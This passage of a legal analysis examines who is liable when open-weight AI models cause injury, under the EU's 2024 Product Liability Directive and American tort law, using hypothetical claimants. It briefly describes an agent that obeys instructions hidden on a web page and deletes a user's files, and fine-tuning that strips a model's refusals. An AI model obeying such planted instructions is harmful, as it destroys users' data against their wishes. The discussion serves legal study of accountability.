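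| The publication of stolen medical records | Not by itself |

The directive does not impose liability for pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may cover them. A person in the position of the Tennessee teenagers could not claim for the sexual images themselves, but could claim for a medically certified psychological illness. The directive also removes the €500 deduction from property claims and the cap that countries such as Germany had put on a manufacturer's total liability for injuries.

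### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges look at what the public may expect, not at what the victim hoped for. They consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can keep learning, and whether it meets the relevant safety rules. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse by a tired worker or a child.

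Warnings can help a manufacturer, but under recital 31 they cannot make an otherwise unsafe product safe, so Tarn could not escape liability by stating in its documentation that the model sometimes makes dangerous mistakes. It also could not rely on the unpredictability of AI, because under recital 32 a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. However, a model is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later.

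How much safety the public is entitled to expect from a free model is still unsettled. Tarn would argue that everyone knows language models make things up. Felix would reply that asking for help with cleaning a water tank is a very ordinary request, and that nobody expects the answer to be instructions for making toxic gas. Felix has the stronger argument if the model regularly gives such answers. If it did so once in a hundred thousand attempts, a judge might find that the public is not entitled to expect fewer mistakes.

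A safety filter is easier to assess. Judges must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" has failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A company that releases a filter meant to block dangerous chemical instructions could therefore face a claim if the filter lets them through, provided the release was commercial.

### Evidence and presumptions

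Felix has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive helps him get evidence. Once he has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order Tarn to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results or records of the training data. Tarn may also have to compile documents that do not yet exist. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing.

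German courts have traditionally ordered much less document disclosure than American litigants are used to. The German government acknowledges that the new disclosure power goes further in some respects than the existing rules, and estimates that claimants will use it in about 1,000 of Germany's roughly 10,000 product liability cases a year.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what Felix would otherwise have to prove. It must presume a defect if:

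- Tarn fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the model breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage while Felix was using the model in a foreseeable way.

The penalty for withholding evidence is especially useful against a foreign developer, which might otherwise ignore a German court's order. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, the same kind of accident that led Traynor to favour strict liability in 1944. A lethal cleaning recipe may be the closest equivalent for a language model, although Tarn would object that a fluent, well-organised answer looks nothing like a malfunction.

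If Felix establishes the defect, and defects of that kind typically cause injuries like his, the court must presume the causal link as well.

A further presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such difficulty, and adds that a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make the causal link hard to prove. Suppose Felix's expert convinces the judge that there is a 60% chance that a defect in the model caused the answer. Felix would lose under the ordinary German standard, which requires near certainty for practical purposes, but he may win under the new presumption, though the directive does not specify what percentage counts as "likely". American courts already ask only whether a claim is more likely than not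 to be true, so the same rule would change less there.

Tarn can rebut all of these presumptions. They also do little for Ruth if she cannot identify the model her attacker used. They concern whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the damage, but she still has to connect the attack to Tarn's product, which is hard if the attacker could have used any of several models.

### What the releaser could not have known

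Tarn has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what Tarn's staff knew. A published paper showing that a training method makes models invent chemical recipes would therefore defeat the defence, even if no one at Tarn had read it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that the defence covers only dangers that nobody could have recognised. In that case, a mineral water bottle had exploded because of a fine crack. The bottler could not detect every cracked bottle, but it knew that some would have cracks, so the court refused the defence. On that reasoning, developers could not rely on the defence by arguing that nobody knows how to make a model fully reliable, or how to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tarn could not defend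 the loss of its model's safeguards as an unknowable risk, since researchers have documented the problem for years.

The defence is more likely to succeed for abilities or tendencies that emerge only after release. Suppose that a year after release, someone finds that an unusual combination of prompts makes Tarn's model recommend lethal drug doses. A judge would have to decide how specifically to define the defect. When Tarn published the weights, it was common knowledge that models sometimes give dangerous medical advice, but not that this combination of prompts would trigger it.

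The defence for undiscoverable defects still applies to software, although member states may restrict it for particular kinds of product. Some guides for businesses overstate its limits. Product Law Perspective, for example, tells companies that they cannot use it for defects in software they still control. The relevant provision, Article 11(2), removes a different defence, that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale.

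### The disclaimer fails

Article 15 requires member states to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits or excludes a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Recital 56 explains that the directive could not protect people if companies could use contracts to avoid liability. Section 18 of the German bill has the same effect.

Neither a contract nor national law may limit this liability, so a court need not examine whether Felix saw Tarn's licence, whether the download made a contract, or whether the capital letters were prominent enough. For the same reason, Tarn cannot rely against this claim on the German law of gifts, which might otherwise have limited its responsibility to gross negligence. A court could still reduce or refuse Felix's compensation if he was careless, for example by ignoring an obvious smell of gas.

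The ban protects the injured person but does not cover the commercial dispute between Tarn and Medley, and it applies only to liability under the directive. If the release falls outside the directive, Tarn's disclaimer again has to satisfy the ordinary rules on standard terms, and Felix has to prove fault. A releaser's lawyers will therefore concentrate on the limits of the directive.

### Are weights software or information?

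Recital 13 says that information is not a product, which excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". The European Parliament and Council did not define software, and neither did the German government, which says it wanted to leave room for future technology. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz* (2025), by the German internet industry association eco, criticises the lack of definitions for both "software" and "AI".

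Tarn could argue that its file of weights is information. The file contains only numbers and does nothing until a separate program, usually written by someone else, loads it and performs the calculations. Recital 13 mentions AI systems but not AI models. The EU's separate AI Act distinguishes the two, because a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. Recital 16 states that digital files as such are not products. The legislators made one exception, for files that direct machines such as 3D printers to make objects, and they could have added another for weights.

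The arguments for treating weights as software seem stronger. According to the recital, software belongs in the directive because it can cause damage "through its execution", and weights determine what happens when someone runs a model. The program that loads them is generic and would behave quite differently with different weights. People don't read weights for their content, as they do an e-book or even source code. Treating weights as information would also let a company avoid strict liability by publishing its model in one file and the few hundred lines of code that run it in another. Still, the directive's text does not settle the question, and no court has ruled on it.

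Whether the weights count as a product matters most to Felix. Dana used Medley's app, which is plainly software, and the maker of a defective component can be liable even if the component would not be a product by itself. Felix loaded the weights into a program he chose, so he may need the weights to qualify as a product by themselves.

Tarn would then cite the horseradish case against him, arguing that it, too, is being blamed for bad advice. But a model's answers come directly from its weights, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink had no influence on what the column recommended. If the weights are software, a tendency to produce dangerous answers is a property of that software. A court could accept this without making anyone strictly liable for an ordinary book.

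Among other components, an adapter should be classified the same way as the model. A safety filter is software under almost any interpretation, at least if its developer supplies a working program. A training dataset looks much more like information, and someone injured by a model because its training data was poisoned would do better to claim against the company that trained the model.

### The open-source exemption

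Article 2(2) exempts software from the directive if it meets two conditions. The software must be free and open-source, and it must be "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity".

Recital 14 describes open-source software as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute and whose source code is openly shared. A plain MIT or Apache licence grants those permissions, but it is less certain that a model released under one has openly shared "source code". The weights are enough to run and fine-tune a model, but not to see how its developer made it. The AI Act's recitals are lenient on this point and treat a model as open if the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. A judge might borrow that approach, although the AI Act has a different purpose.

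Models released under restrictive licences have a weaker claim to open-source status. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that sell access to the model to negotiate separate terms, and Meta's licence for Llama prohibits many uses. Neither gives everyone the freedom that recital 14 describes. In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the Commission said that a licence is not free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or makes large users obtain a separate licence. It left room for narrow restrictions on especially dangerous uses, so a developer that bans cyberattacks in its licence might keep its open-source status.

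Losing that status does not by itself bring a model under the directive, which covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A student who posts a model for fun under a licence that prohibits commercial use has not released open-source software, but has not placed a product on the market either. The student does lose the benefit of statements in recital 14, such as that putting open-source software in a public repository is not in itself commercial. For a company, a restrictive licence does more damage as evidence of commercial activity than through the loss of open-source status, because a clause like Moonshot's shows that the developer hopes to be paid.

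Most cases will therefore depend on what "commercial activity" means. Supplying software is clearly commercial if the developer charges for it, or if the developer receives personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supplying software for free can also be commercial, because the directive expressly covers products that a business supplies free of charge. Recital 26 mentions products given away in a sponsoring campaign.

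heise's *EU directive* points out that the exemption resembles the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law's recitals are more detailed. They treat it as a sign of commercial activity if a developer charges more for technical support than the support costs, or provides a platform through which it earns money from other services. They also make clear that how someone financed the development of open-source software is irrelevant to whether the supply is commercial. Courts are likely to find these examples useful, but they do not have to follow them.

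Read literally, the "or" in this wording would exempt software that a volunteer developed even when a company later sells it, because the software was "developed" outside a business. That reading can't be right, because under recital 15, a manufacturer should be liable for open-source components that it builds into a commercial product. A sensible court would look at what the particular defendant did.

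### Four releasers

Joost is the easiest case because he altered the model as a hobby and gave it away. The directive does not apply to him, though he may have other responsibility for his changes. His position would be less certain if he offered early access to subscribers or used downloads to collect email addresses for advertising. Small donations should not matter. The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals allow donations taken without the intention of making a profit, and it would be odd to treat Joost as a manufacturer because he received a few.

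A university that posts weights alongside a research paper should normally be exempt as well, because Recital 14 presumes that non-profit organisations supply open-source software outside a business unless the circumstances show otherwise. But public funding and good intentions do not guarantee an exemption. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with defective fluid before a transplant. Another public hospital had made the fluid and the patient paid nothing, but the Court of Justice rejected the argument that the fluid had no economic purpose. Recital 26 of the new directive reflects that ruling by including products made for publicly funded services. A university hospital that gives patients a diagnostic app built on its own model therefore looks much more exposed to liability than a laboratory that publishes the same weights for other researchers.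 Courts will have to decide the cases in between, such as a model that a university develops with a company and then licenses to it.

Suppose that Tarn, a company, publishes weights to attract customers to a paid version on its own servers. It receives neither money nor personal data from Felix, so it could invoke the sentence in recital 14 about public repositories. But that sentence has an exception for supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a free sample that advertises a paid service has the "economic or business character" to which recital 26 refers. Januschewsky reaches a similar conclusion, with some hesitation, about free tools on a business's website, because the business context outweighs the lack of a price. A court would probably treat Tarn's release as commercial too. The case for liability is even stronger where a developer seeks a share of the revenue that others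 earn from its model, as Huxiu reports Moonshot does.

The recitals do, however, support an exemption if one of Tarn's researchers publishes a small experimental model that the company neither sells nor uses to promote anything. Cases are harder when the company benefits indirectly, such as by recruiting engineers, pleasing investors or making a competitor's paid model less attractive. Almost any corporate release brings some benefit of this kind. If all such benefits count as commercial, companies are almost unable to use the exemption, but ignoring them entirely lets a company avoid strict liability by separating the free model from the product that funds it.

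A more sensible test would be whether the release is part of a plan to earn money from the model or from services around it, but the directive does not explicitly state that test.

The directive treats a laboratory in China or the United States in the same way, provided that it supplies the model on the EU market. Injured people may also have a claim against whoever imports the model. For physical goods sold online, the test under EU safety rules is whether the seller directs its offer at customers in the EU, for example by delivering there. Downloads involve no delivery address, but documentation in German, a European sales team or partnerships with European hosts would suggest that the laboratory is targeting the EU. MiniMax could argue that it is not, because its licence for the video model H3 excludes the EU, but this argument would be weaker if it knew that thousands of Europeans download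 the model anyway. It is undecided whether merely leaving a file accessible from Europe counts as supplying it on the EU market, and a German judgment, like an American one, could be hard to enforce in China.

### Less control, fewer duties

A manufacturer's responsibility normally depends on how safe the product was when it went on the market. The directive extends that responsibility for as long as the product remains within the "manufacturer's control", which includes the time when the manufacturer can supply updates.

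Suppose that Tarn also offers its model through an API, and that in 2028 researchers discover a cheap way to stop models from giving dangerous chemical advice. Tarn still controls the model on its servers, so a court can judge that model by the safety that people are entitled to expect in 2028. Tarn cannot defend itself by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the model became unsafe only because Tarn failed to supply a necessary update. It also has to keep up with new research, because the defence for undiscoverable defects takes account of what became known while Tarn was in control. These rules may not apply to the copy on Felix's computer. If Tarn's control ended with the download, a court has to judge that copy by the standards and knowledge of the day Tarn released it.

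The result resembles the incentive that Ramakrishnan and Nobel and colleagues found in American law, where the least reversible form of release may carry the least legal risk. Recital 51 excuses a manufacturer for failing to fix a product when supplying or installing the update is outside its control. That may seem fair, but Tarn gave up this control voluntarily.

Felix could reply that Article 4(5) refers to the ability to "supply" updates, not to install them. Tarn can supply one by publishing a corrected version or a small adapter on the page from which Felix downloaded the model, as many developers do. Felix could also cite the commentary on the German bill, in which the federal government expects a manufacturer that can still influence a product through updates to adapt it to new safety requirements. If a court agrees, a releaser that maintains its models keeps more responsibility than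 one that uploads a file and never updates it. That would give releasers an unfortunate incentive not to maintain their models, although those that do have some protection, because a court can reduce the compensation of a user who negligently ignored an available update.

His other reply is that the public may reasonably expect more safety on the day of release from a product that nobody can repair later. Manufacturers of pacemakers cannot fix every hidden fault with a software patch, and in *Boston Scientific* (2015) the Court of Justice set particularly high safety expectations for such devices because of their purpose and the vulnerability of patients. The court did not base its decision on how hard pacemakers are to repair, so the comparison is only partial. But under Article 7 judges must consider all the circumstances, and surely one of them is that a model's safeguards have to last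 without any help from its developer.

The directive also treats someone else's modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it. An open licence permits everyone to modify the model, and whether this general permission counts as authorisation will affect how Tarn and Joost share responsibility.

### When a criminal is involved

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a criminal who exploits a security flaw in a product. This rule is more generous to victims than the American cases about intervening crimes, because the manufacturer of a defective product cannot shift the loss to an untraceable hacker.

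The rule works well when the AI itself is the target of an attack. Suppose Felix uses Tarn's model as an agent to sort his files, and the agent reads a web page where a criminal has hidden instructions. The agent follows them and deletes his family photographs. Tarn is liable for the loss if it released the model commercially and the model was less resistant to this trick than the public is entitled to expect.

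Ruth's case is different because the criminal used Tarn's model to attack something else. Article 13 helps her only after she has shown that the model was defective, and it did what its user wanted. Recital 46 is another obstacle because it describes reasonably foreseeable use as including use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Breaking into a hospital's network is predictable, but it isn't lawful. The recital deals with the presumption for obvious malfunctions, so it does not strictly control the general test for a defect. Still, Article 7 also refers to "reasonably foreseeable use", and a court would probably give the phrase the same meaning there, so the criminal's use of the model would not by itself make it defective.

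She could argue that Article 7 lists foreseeable use as one circumstance among many, and that safety rules about cybersecurity would make no sense if judges had to ignore criminals. She could add that the public, which includes hospital patients, is entitled to expect that a company will not distribute a model that can attack hospitals if a hobbyist can remove its safeguards. This argument has some chance, particularly if Tarn advertised its safeguards as robust. But it would extend a law about unsafe products to the decision to supply a dangerous tool that works properly, and the text offers little support for that.

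The directive may give her a better defendant, the manufacturer of the hospital's software or of the equipment that kept her alive. If the attacker got in through a flaw in that product, its manufacturer could be strictly liable. Recital 55 describes almost exactly her situation.

She would probably have to sue Tarn under national law and prove fault. The directive does not affect such claims, and in Germany she could rely on section 823 of the Civil Code, which covers careless injury to a person's body or health. The abandoned AI Liability Directive might have helped her. If she had proved that Tarn was at fault and that its model's output led to the attack, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the output. She would still have had to find out which model the criminal used.

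## Who answers when others have modified the model or built it into a product?

Several parties contributed to the advice that damaged Dana's kidneys. Suppose a university had published the collection of health discussions on which Tarn trained its model. Tarn released the weights, Joost altered them, a hosting site stored both versions, and Medley built Joost's version into its app. A pharmacy chain offered the app on its website, where Dana subscribed.

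Medley is the obvious defendant. It sold the finished product, and a manufacturer is responsible for the parts it chooses, as Buick was for MacPherson's wheel. Medley also looks careless, because a company that gives medical advice should worry about a model marketed as no longer refusing anything. Nobel and colleagues suggest a "duty to inquire", which would require anyone building on an open component to read its documentation and known flaws, with more care where the stakes are higher. They add that American courts have not clarified when such a duty exists, and that a company can't inspect what the releaser kept secret. But Medley is a start-up and could go bankrupt, so Dana needs to know who else would have to pay.

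### The maker of a part in American law

Under section 5 of the *Restatement* on product liability, a commercial supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the harm, or if the supplier substantially participates in building the component into the product and the combination is defective. Otherwise, the supplier of a sound component is not responsible for what others make with it.

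This rule protected DuPont in the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996). A small company called Vitek used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants, which broke up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was a safe material with many uses and Vitek had designed the implants.

Tarn would compare its model to Teflon. The comparison works if Medley's design caused the injury, for instance by cutting warnings out of the answers, but it is weaker if the model itself confidently recommends dangerous drug combinations. People commonly ask language models about medicines, so Dana can argue that this tendency is a defect in the component, whatever Medley did with it.

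The claim against Google over Character A.I. concerned Google's participation in the app. The judge relied on Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" in integrating its models into the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). Dana cannot use this argument against Tarn, because Tarn has never spoken to Medley. The argument is stronger against a releaser whose engineers help customers adapt the model, as Moonshot AI may do under its support agreement with DigitalOcean.

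The university is unlikely to be held liable, because its dataset is information, like the mushroom book in *Winter*, and Tarn decided what to train on and what to filter out. A negligence claim against the university is more plausible if it knew that the dataset contained dangerous falsehoods and did not mention them.

### When somebody has altered the model

Manufacturers have long defended themselves by showing that someone changed the product after it left their hands. New York's version of this defence is especially strong. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was caught inside. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". This precedent would strongly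 favour Tarn, since Joost did much the same to the model's refusals.

The same court later limited the defence. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim over a forklift go to trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had designed the forklift to work with its overhead guard removed. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a teenage employee after a shop had taken off its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. New Jersey goes further, and under *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if it could have foreseen the alteration.

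*Lopez* is the best of these cases for a claimant against Tarn. A releaser publishes weights partly so that people can change them, and knows that people can easily remove the model's refusals. Tarn would reply that the forklift's maker could have welded the guard on, whereas nobody knows how to make a model's safeguards permanent. Tarn would be right about weights that anyone can download, but it could have kept its weights on its own servers. A warning claim would do little to help Dana or Ruth, because Joost knew what he was removing.

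Dana may be able to avoid this argument by testing both versions of the model. Both are still online, so an expert can put her question to each of them several hundred times. Few people injured by an altered machine can test an unaltered copy so easily. If Tarn's original recommends the dangerous combination as often as Joost's version does, the alteration did not cause her injury and the defence fails. If only Joost's version recommends it, Tarn has a strong defence in New York and a weaker one in New Jersey.

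### Joost, the hosting site and the pharmacy

American product liability covers every commercial seller in the chain, including those that did not create the defect, so Ramakrishnan fears that extending it to non-commercial releases would also catch hobbyists. He accepts that one argument for strict liability could count against them. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California appeal court considered whether the defendant might be the only member of the chain the victim could sue, and a hobbyist may be in that position when the developer is out of reach. That seems a poor reason to sue Joost, who has no money. Negligence is a better basis for a claim against him, because he removed the safeguards on purpose and the likely results were easy to foresee.

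*Loomis* is also relevant to the hosting site's liability. A hoverboard that a woman bought through Amazon from another seller caught fire, and the court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had placed itself between buyer and seller. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control whose Chinese seller could not be found. It held that Amazon was not a "seller" under Texas law because it had never owned the remote.

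A site that lets people download models for free is less like a seller than Amazon is. It could also invoke Section 230, although it is unclear whether that law covers model weights. Nobel and colleagues suggest that courts could hold hosts liable for misuse they could have foreseen and prevented, but warn that this might discourage an essential service. Liability is most reasonable when a host keeps distributing a model after learning that it is used mainly for crime.

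Companies that run models on their servers for customers may be as able to monitor use as app makers are, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. If the criminal who attacked Ruth's hospital had rented Joost's version from such a company, she could ask why the company did not notice the misuse.

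If the pharmacy merely sold subscriptions, many states protect it as an innocent seller, though often with an exception. In Texas, a seller loses this protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the reach of the court, so Medley's bankruptcy could expose the pharmacy to liability. If the pharmacy presented the app's advice as its own, it may also be liable for carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about fares and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

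### Free parts in commercial products in the EU

If Dana lived in Germany, she could claim against both Medley and Tarn, the maker of the defective component, under Article 8(1) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive. Each would be liable for the full amount. If her damages were €400,000 and Medley were insolvent, she could collect all of it from Tarn, provided that Tarn's release was commercial.

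If a university laboratory had released the weights outside any commercial activity, the laboratory would be exempt, but under recital 15 Medley would still be liable for defects in the free software it used. Medley would owe Dana the full €400,000 for a flaw it did not create and could not see. The same applies to any work Joost did as a hobby.

The open-source exemption therefore doesn't hurt Dana as long as a solvent company sold her the product, but Felix loses his entire strict liability claim because he got the model directly from the releaser and ran it himself.

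A component maker has a defence under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to its manufacturer's instructions. Suppose Medley's app instructs the model to answer in one sentence and never to suggest seeing a doctor. Tarn is not liable if it proves that these restrictions caused the dangerous advice. The defence is less certain if the model's answer was wrong about the drugs and the app then removed the caveats, because both companies contributed to the defect.

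The directive does not settle whether a training dataset is a component of a model. Article 4 defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that a manufacturer integrates into a product, including raw materials. A dataset would probably not qualify, even as a raw material, because the finished weights do not contain it as a car contains a wheel.

### Did Joost make a new product?

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. Joost supplies nothing commercially, but suppose he had a business selling altered models.

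Article 4(18) refers first to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- it changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Removing a model's refusals increases the risk. For one model from the Chinese company Zhipu, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut refusals of dangerous requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the chairs of two US House committees, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

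The word "foresee" causes the difficulty. Every competent developer knows that people will strip out the refusals. If Tarn wrote this in its risk assessment, the change was foreseen on a literal reading, so it was not substantial and Joost is not a manufacturer. Tarn could still argue, under Article 11(1)(c), that the defect arose only after release. Dana might then have no claim against either of them. Had Tarn never considered the problem, Joost would be liable, so a developer could also benefit from a careless risk assessment under the literal reading.

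Recital 39 leaves out this condition and limits the test to whether the change affects the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety rules or its risk profile. But a recital cannot override an article, and the EU's general product safety regulation, which the recital refers to, also requires that the initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.

A better reading is that a manufacturer "foresees" a change when it has planned for the change and assessed the result as acceptably safe. Routine updates and fine-tuning on a customer's own documents would qualify. A carmaker may predict that some owners will disconnect the brakes, but it has not assessed a car without brakes as safe. On this reading, Joost's version is a new product, and he is responsible for it as its manufacturer.

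That would not necessarily free Tarn from liability. Dana could still argue that the original model was defective when it was released, because the public is entitled to expect safeguards that cost more than a few thousand dollars to remove. Tarn's best answer is that no open-weight model has such safeguards.

Courts should be wary of measuring modifications by computing power. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act do this for a different purpose. They generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Joost's fine-tuning removed the model's main protection but would fall far below that threshold.

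Article 8(2) also covers only modifications outside the manufacturer's control. A change that Tarn "authorises or consents to" is within its control, so Tarn cannot blame Joost for a defect that arose later. The MIT licence expressly permits everyone to modify the software, which looks like consent, but a court would probably want something more specific, such as Tarn presenting Joost's version as part of its own product. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to somebody else's component merely by making integration possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. An open licence does more than fail to prohibit changes, but it approves none in particular, and Tarn does not know what most downloaders do. A licence that forbids people to remove the safeguards would help Tarn here, even though it would not stop them from doing so.

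If the businessman Joost counts as a manufacturer, Article 11(1)(g) gives him a defence where the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". The rule makes sense for a reconditioned washing machine with a new motor and an old door, but a model has no separate part for drug interactions, and fine-tuning can shift its behaviour on subjects the fine-tuner never thought about. Comparing how the original and modified models behave, as Dana's expert did, would be more sensible. If the original gives the same bad advice just as often, Joost should have his defence. He has to prove this, so he would be wise to keep a copy of the original.

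### Who pays in the end

Once Medley has paid Dana, it can try to recover the money from others liable for the same damage. Article 14 leaves the details to national law. The directive gives Medley no such right against an exempt laboratory or the hobbyist Joost, because it did not make either of them liable to Dana.

Article 12(2) gives small software companies extra protection by allowing a manufacturer that builds their software into its product to agree by contract not to pursue them. Under the EU's definition, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting its partner and linked companies. The company must meet this definition when it puts the software on the market. A laboratory that qualifies at release therefore keeps the protection even if it is worth billions when a claim arrives.

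It is doubtful whether an ordinary open-source licence amounts to such an agreement. The MIT licence excludes liability for "any claim", which is broad enough to cover recourse, but it does not mention recourse explicitly, and Medley may never have accepted the licence as a contract. A small releaser would be safer with an express waiver of recourse and a box to tick to accept it. Larger releasers such as Moonshot cannot rely on Article 12(2), so the effect of their disclaimers depends on national law.

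### Importers and platforms

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive makes the importer of the product or component liable alongside the manufacturer, as well as any representative the manufacturer has formally appointed in the EU. If there is neither an importer nor a representative, the injured person can claim against a fulfilment service provider, meaning a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch.

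These rules fit physical goods better than downloads. An importer is whoever first supplies a foreign product on the EU market in the course of business. If a Chinese laboratory offers its weights directly to Europeans, then arguably the laboratory is the first supplier and there is no importer. Felix does not become an importer by downloading a file for his own use. A website that stores files does not pack or dispatch anything in the ordinary sense.

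A site that hosts models might be a distributor if it supplies them as part of its business. A distributor is liable only if the victim asks it to name a responsible party in the EU, or the distributor that supplied it, and the distributor fails to do so within a month. A platform through which consumers make contracts with traders can be liable in the same way, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. This platform rule will seldom apply, because model pages usually display the developer's name prominently.

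A company that puts its own name on someone else's model can't make that argument, because the directive treats it as the manufacturer. The directive also treats a company that develops a product for its own use as the manufacturer. A European hotel group that adapts an open model to answer guests' questions could therefore be strictly liable for harm caused by the adapted model, even though the group never sold any software.

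### Releasers whom nobody can reach

These rules matter because so many open models come from Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In their report, the committees' chairs warn that companies download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

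Bot Mutiny's summary describes three companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, and replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take it six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

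If Airbnb's assistant, running on an Alibaba model, wrongly told a guest that a faulty gas heater was safe, the guest could sue Airbnb, a wealthy American company. Airbnb would struggle to recover the loss from Alibaba. Its only contract with Alibaba would be a licence that disclaims all liability. It would have to serve the papers through the Chinese authorities, which often takes many months, and persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction over Alibaba. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. Chinese courts have recognised several American judgments since 2017, but claimants can't count on this.

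Some Chinese developers have more reason than others to comply with an American judgment. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it sells cloud services in the United States, so it has business there to protect. A laboratory with no American office or assets can ignore a judgment much more easily.

In practice, a company that builds on a model whose releaser is unreachable has to cover its customers' losses from the model's defects. This seems fair when the company is large, since it chose the model to save money and can test it, add filters and buy insurance. It is harsher on a start-up, and it doesn't help customers if the start-up fails. Such a model is therefore not really free, and a business comparing it with a paid model should count what a supplier's promise to share the cost of claims would be worth.

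The arrangement doesn't help people in Ruth's position. The House chairs describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. No company like Airbnb was involved. The victims could seek compensation from an unknown criminal, the publisher of a free tool or a Chinese laboratory, or they could blame the banks' security.

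Ruth's hospital, like those banks, might be her only realistic defendant. Article 8(5) of the directive allows, but does not require, EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of defective products when the liable parties are insolvent or nobody is liable under the directive. To claim from such a scheme, Ruth would first have to show that the model was defective, even though it did exactly what a criminal asked.

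## What precautions could a releaser have taken?

In a negligence claim, Felix, Dana and Ruth each have to name something that Tarn should have done but didn't. A precaution that would have protected one of them may be useless to another. A safeguard trained into the model would still have been in place when Felix asked about his water tank. But Joost could have removed it from the version behind Dana's app, and Ruth's attacker would have tried to undo whatever Tarn had done.

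### Comparing the model with a safer one

An American claim for defective design usually depends on a similar question. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. According to the California instruction that Ramakrishnan reprints, jurors should consider:

- how serious the potential harm is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer alternative design was feasible when the defendant made the product;
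- what the alternative would have cost;
- what disadvantages it would have had;
- any other relevant factor.

This is close to Hand's formula. In many states, unlike California, the claimant has to prove that a reasonable alternative existed.

Feasibility depends on the date of manufacture, so Felix can't rely on a training method published a year later. He may want to tell the jury that Tarn's next model answers his question safely. Federal courts do not accept a later improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, because that might make companies afraid to improve their products. They may admit evidence of the improvement if the company denies that it was feasible. California's supreme court allowed evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

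An alternative design is hard to specify for a model's weights because nobody designed them. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is part of the model's design. But the only sure way to learn how a differently trained model would behave is to train one.

Felix has an advantage over someone suing about a closed model. His expert can fine-tune a copy of Tarn's weights to warn people about dangerous mixtures, then check that the copy still answers other questions as well as before. This gives Felix a working alternative design with a known cost.

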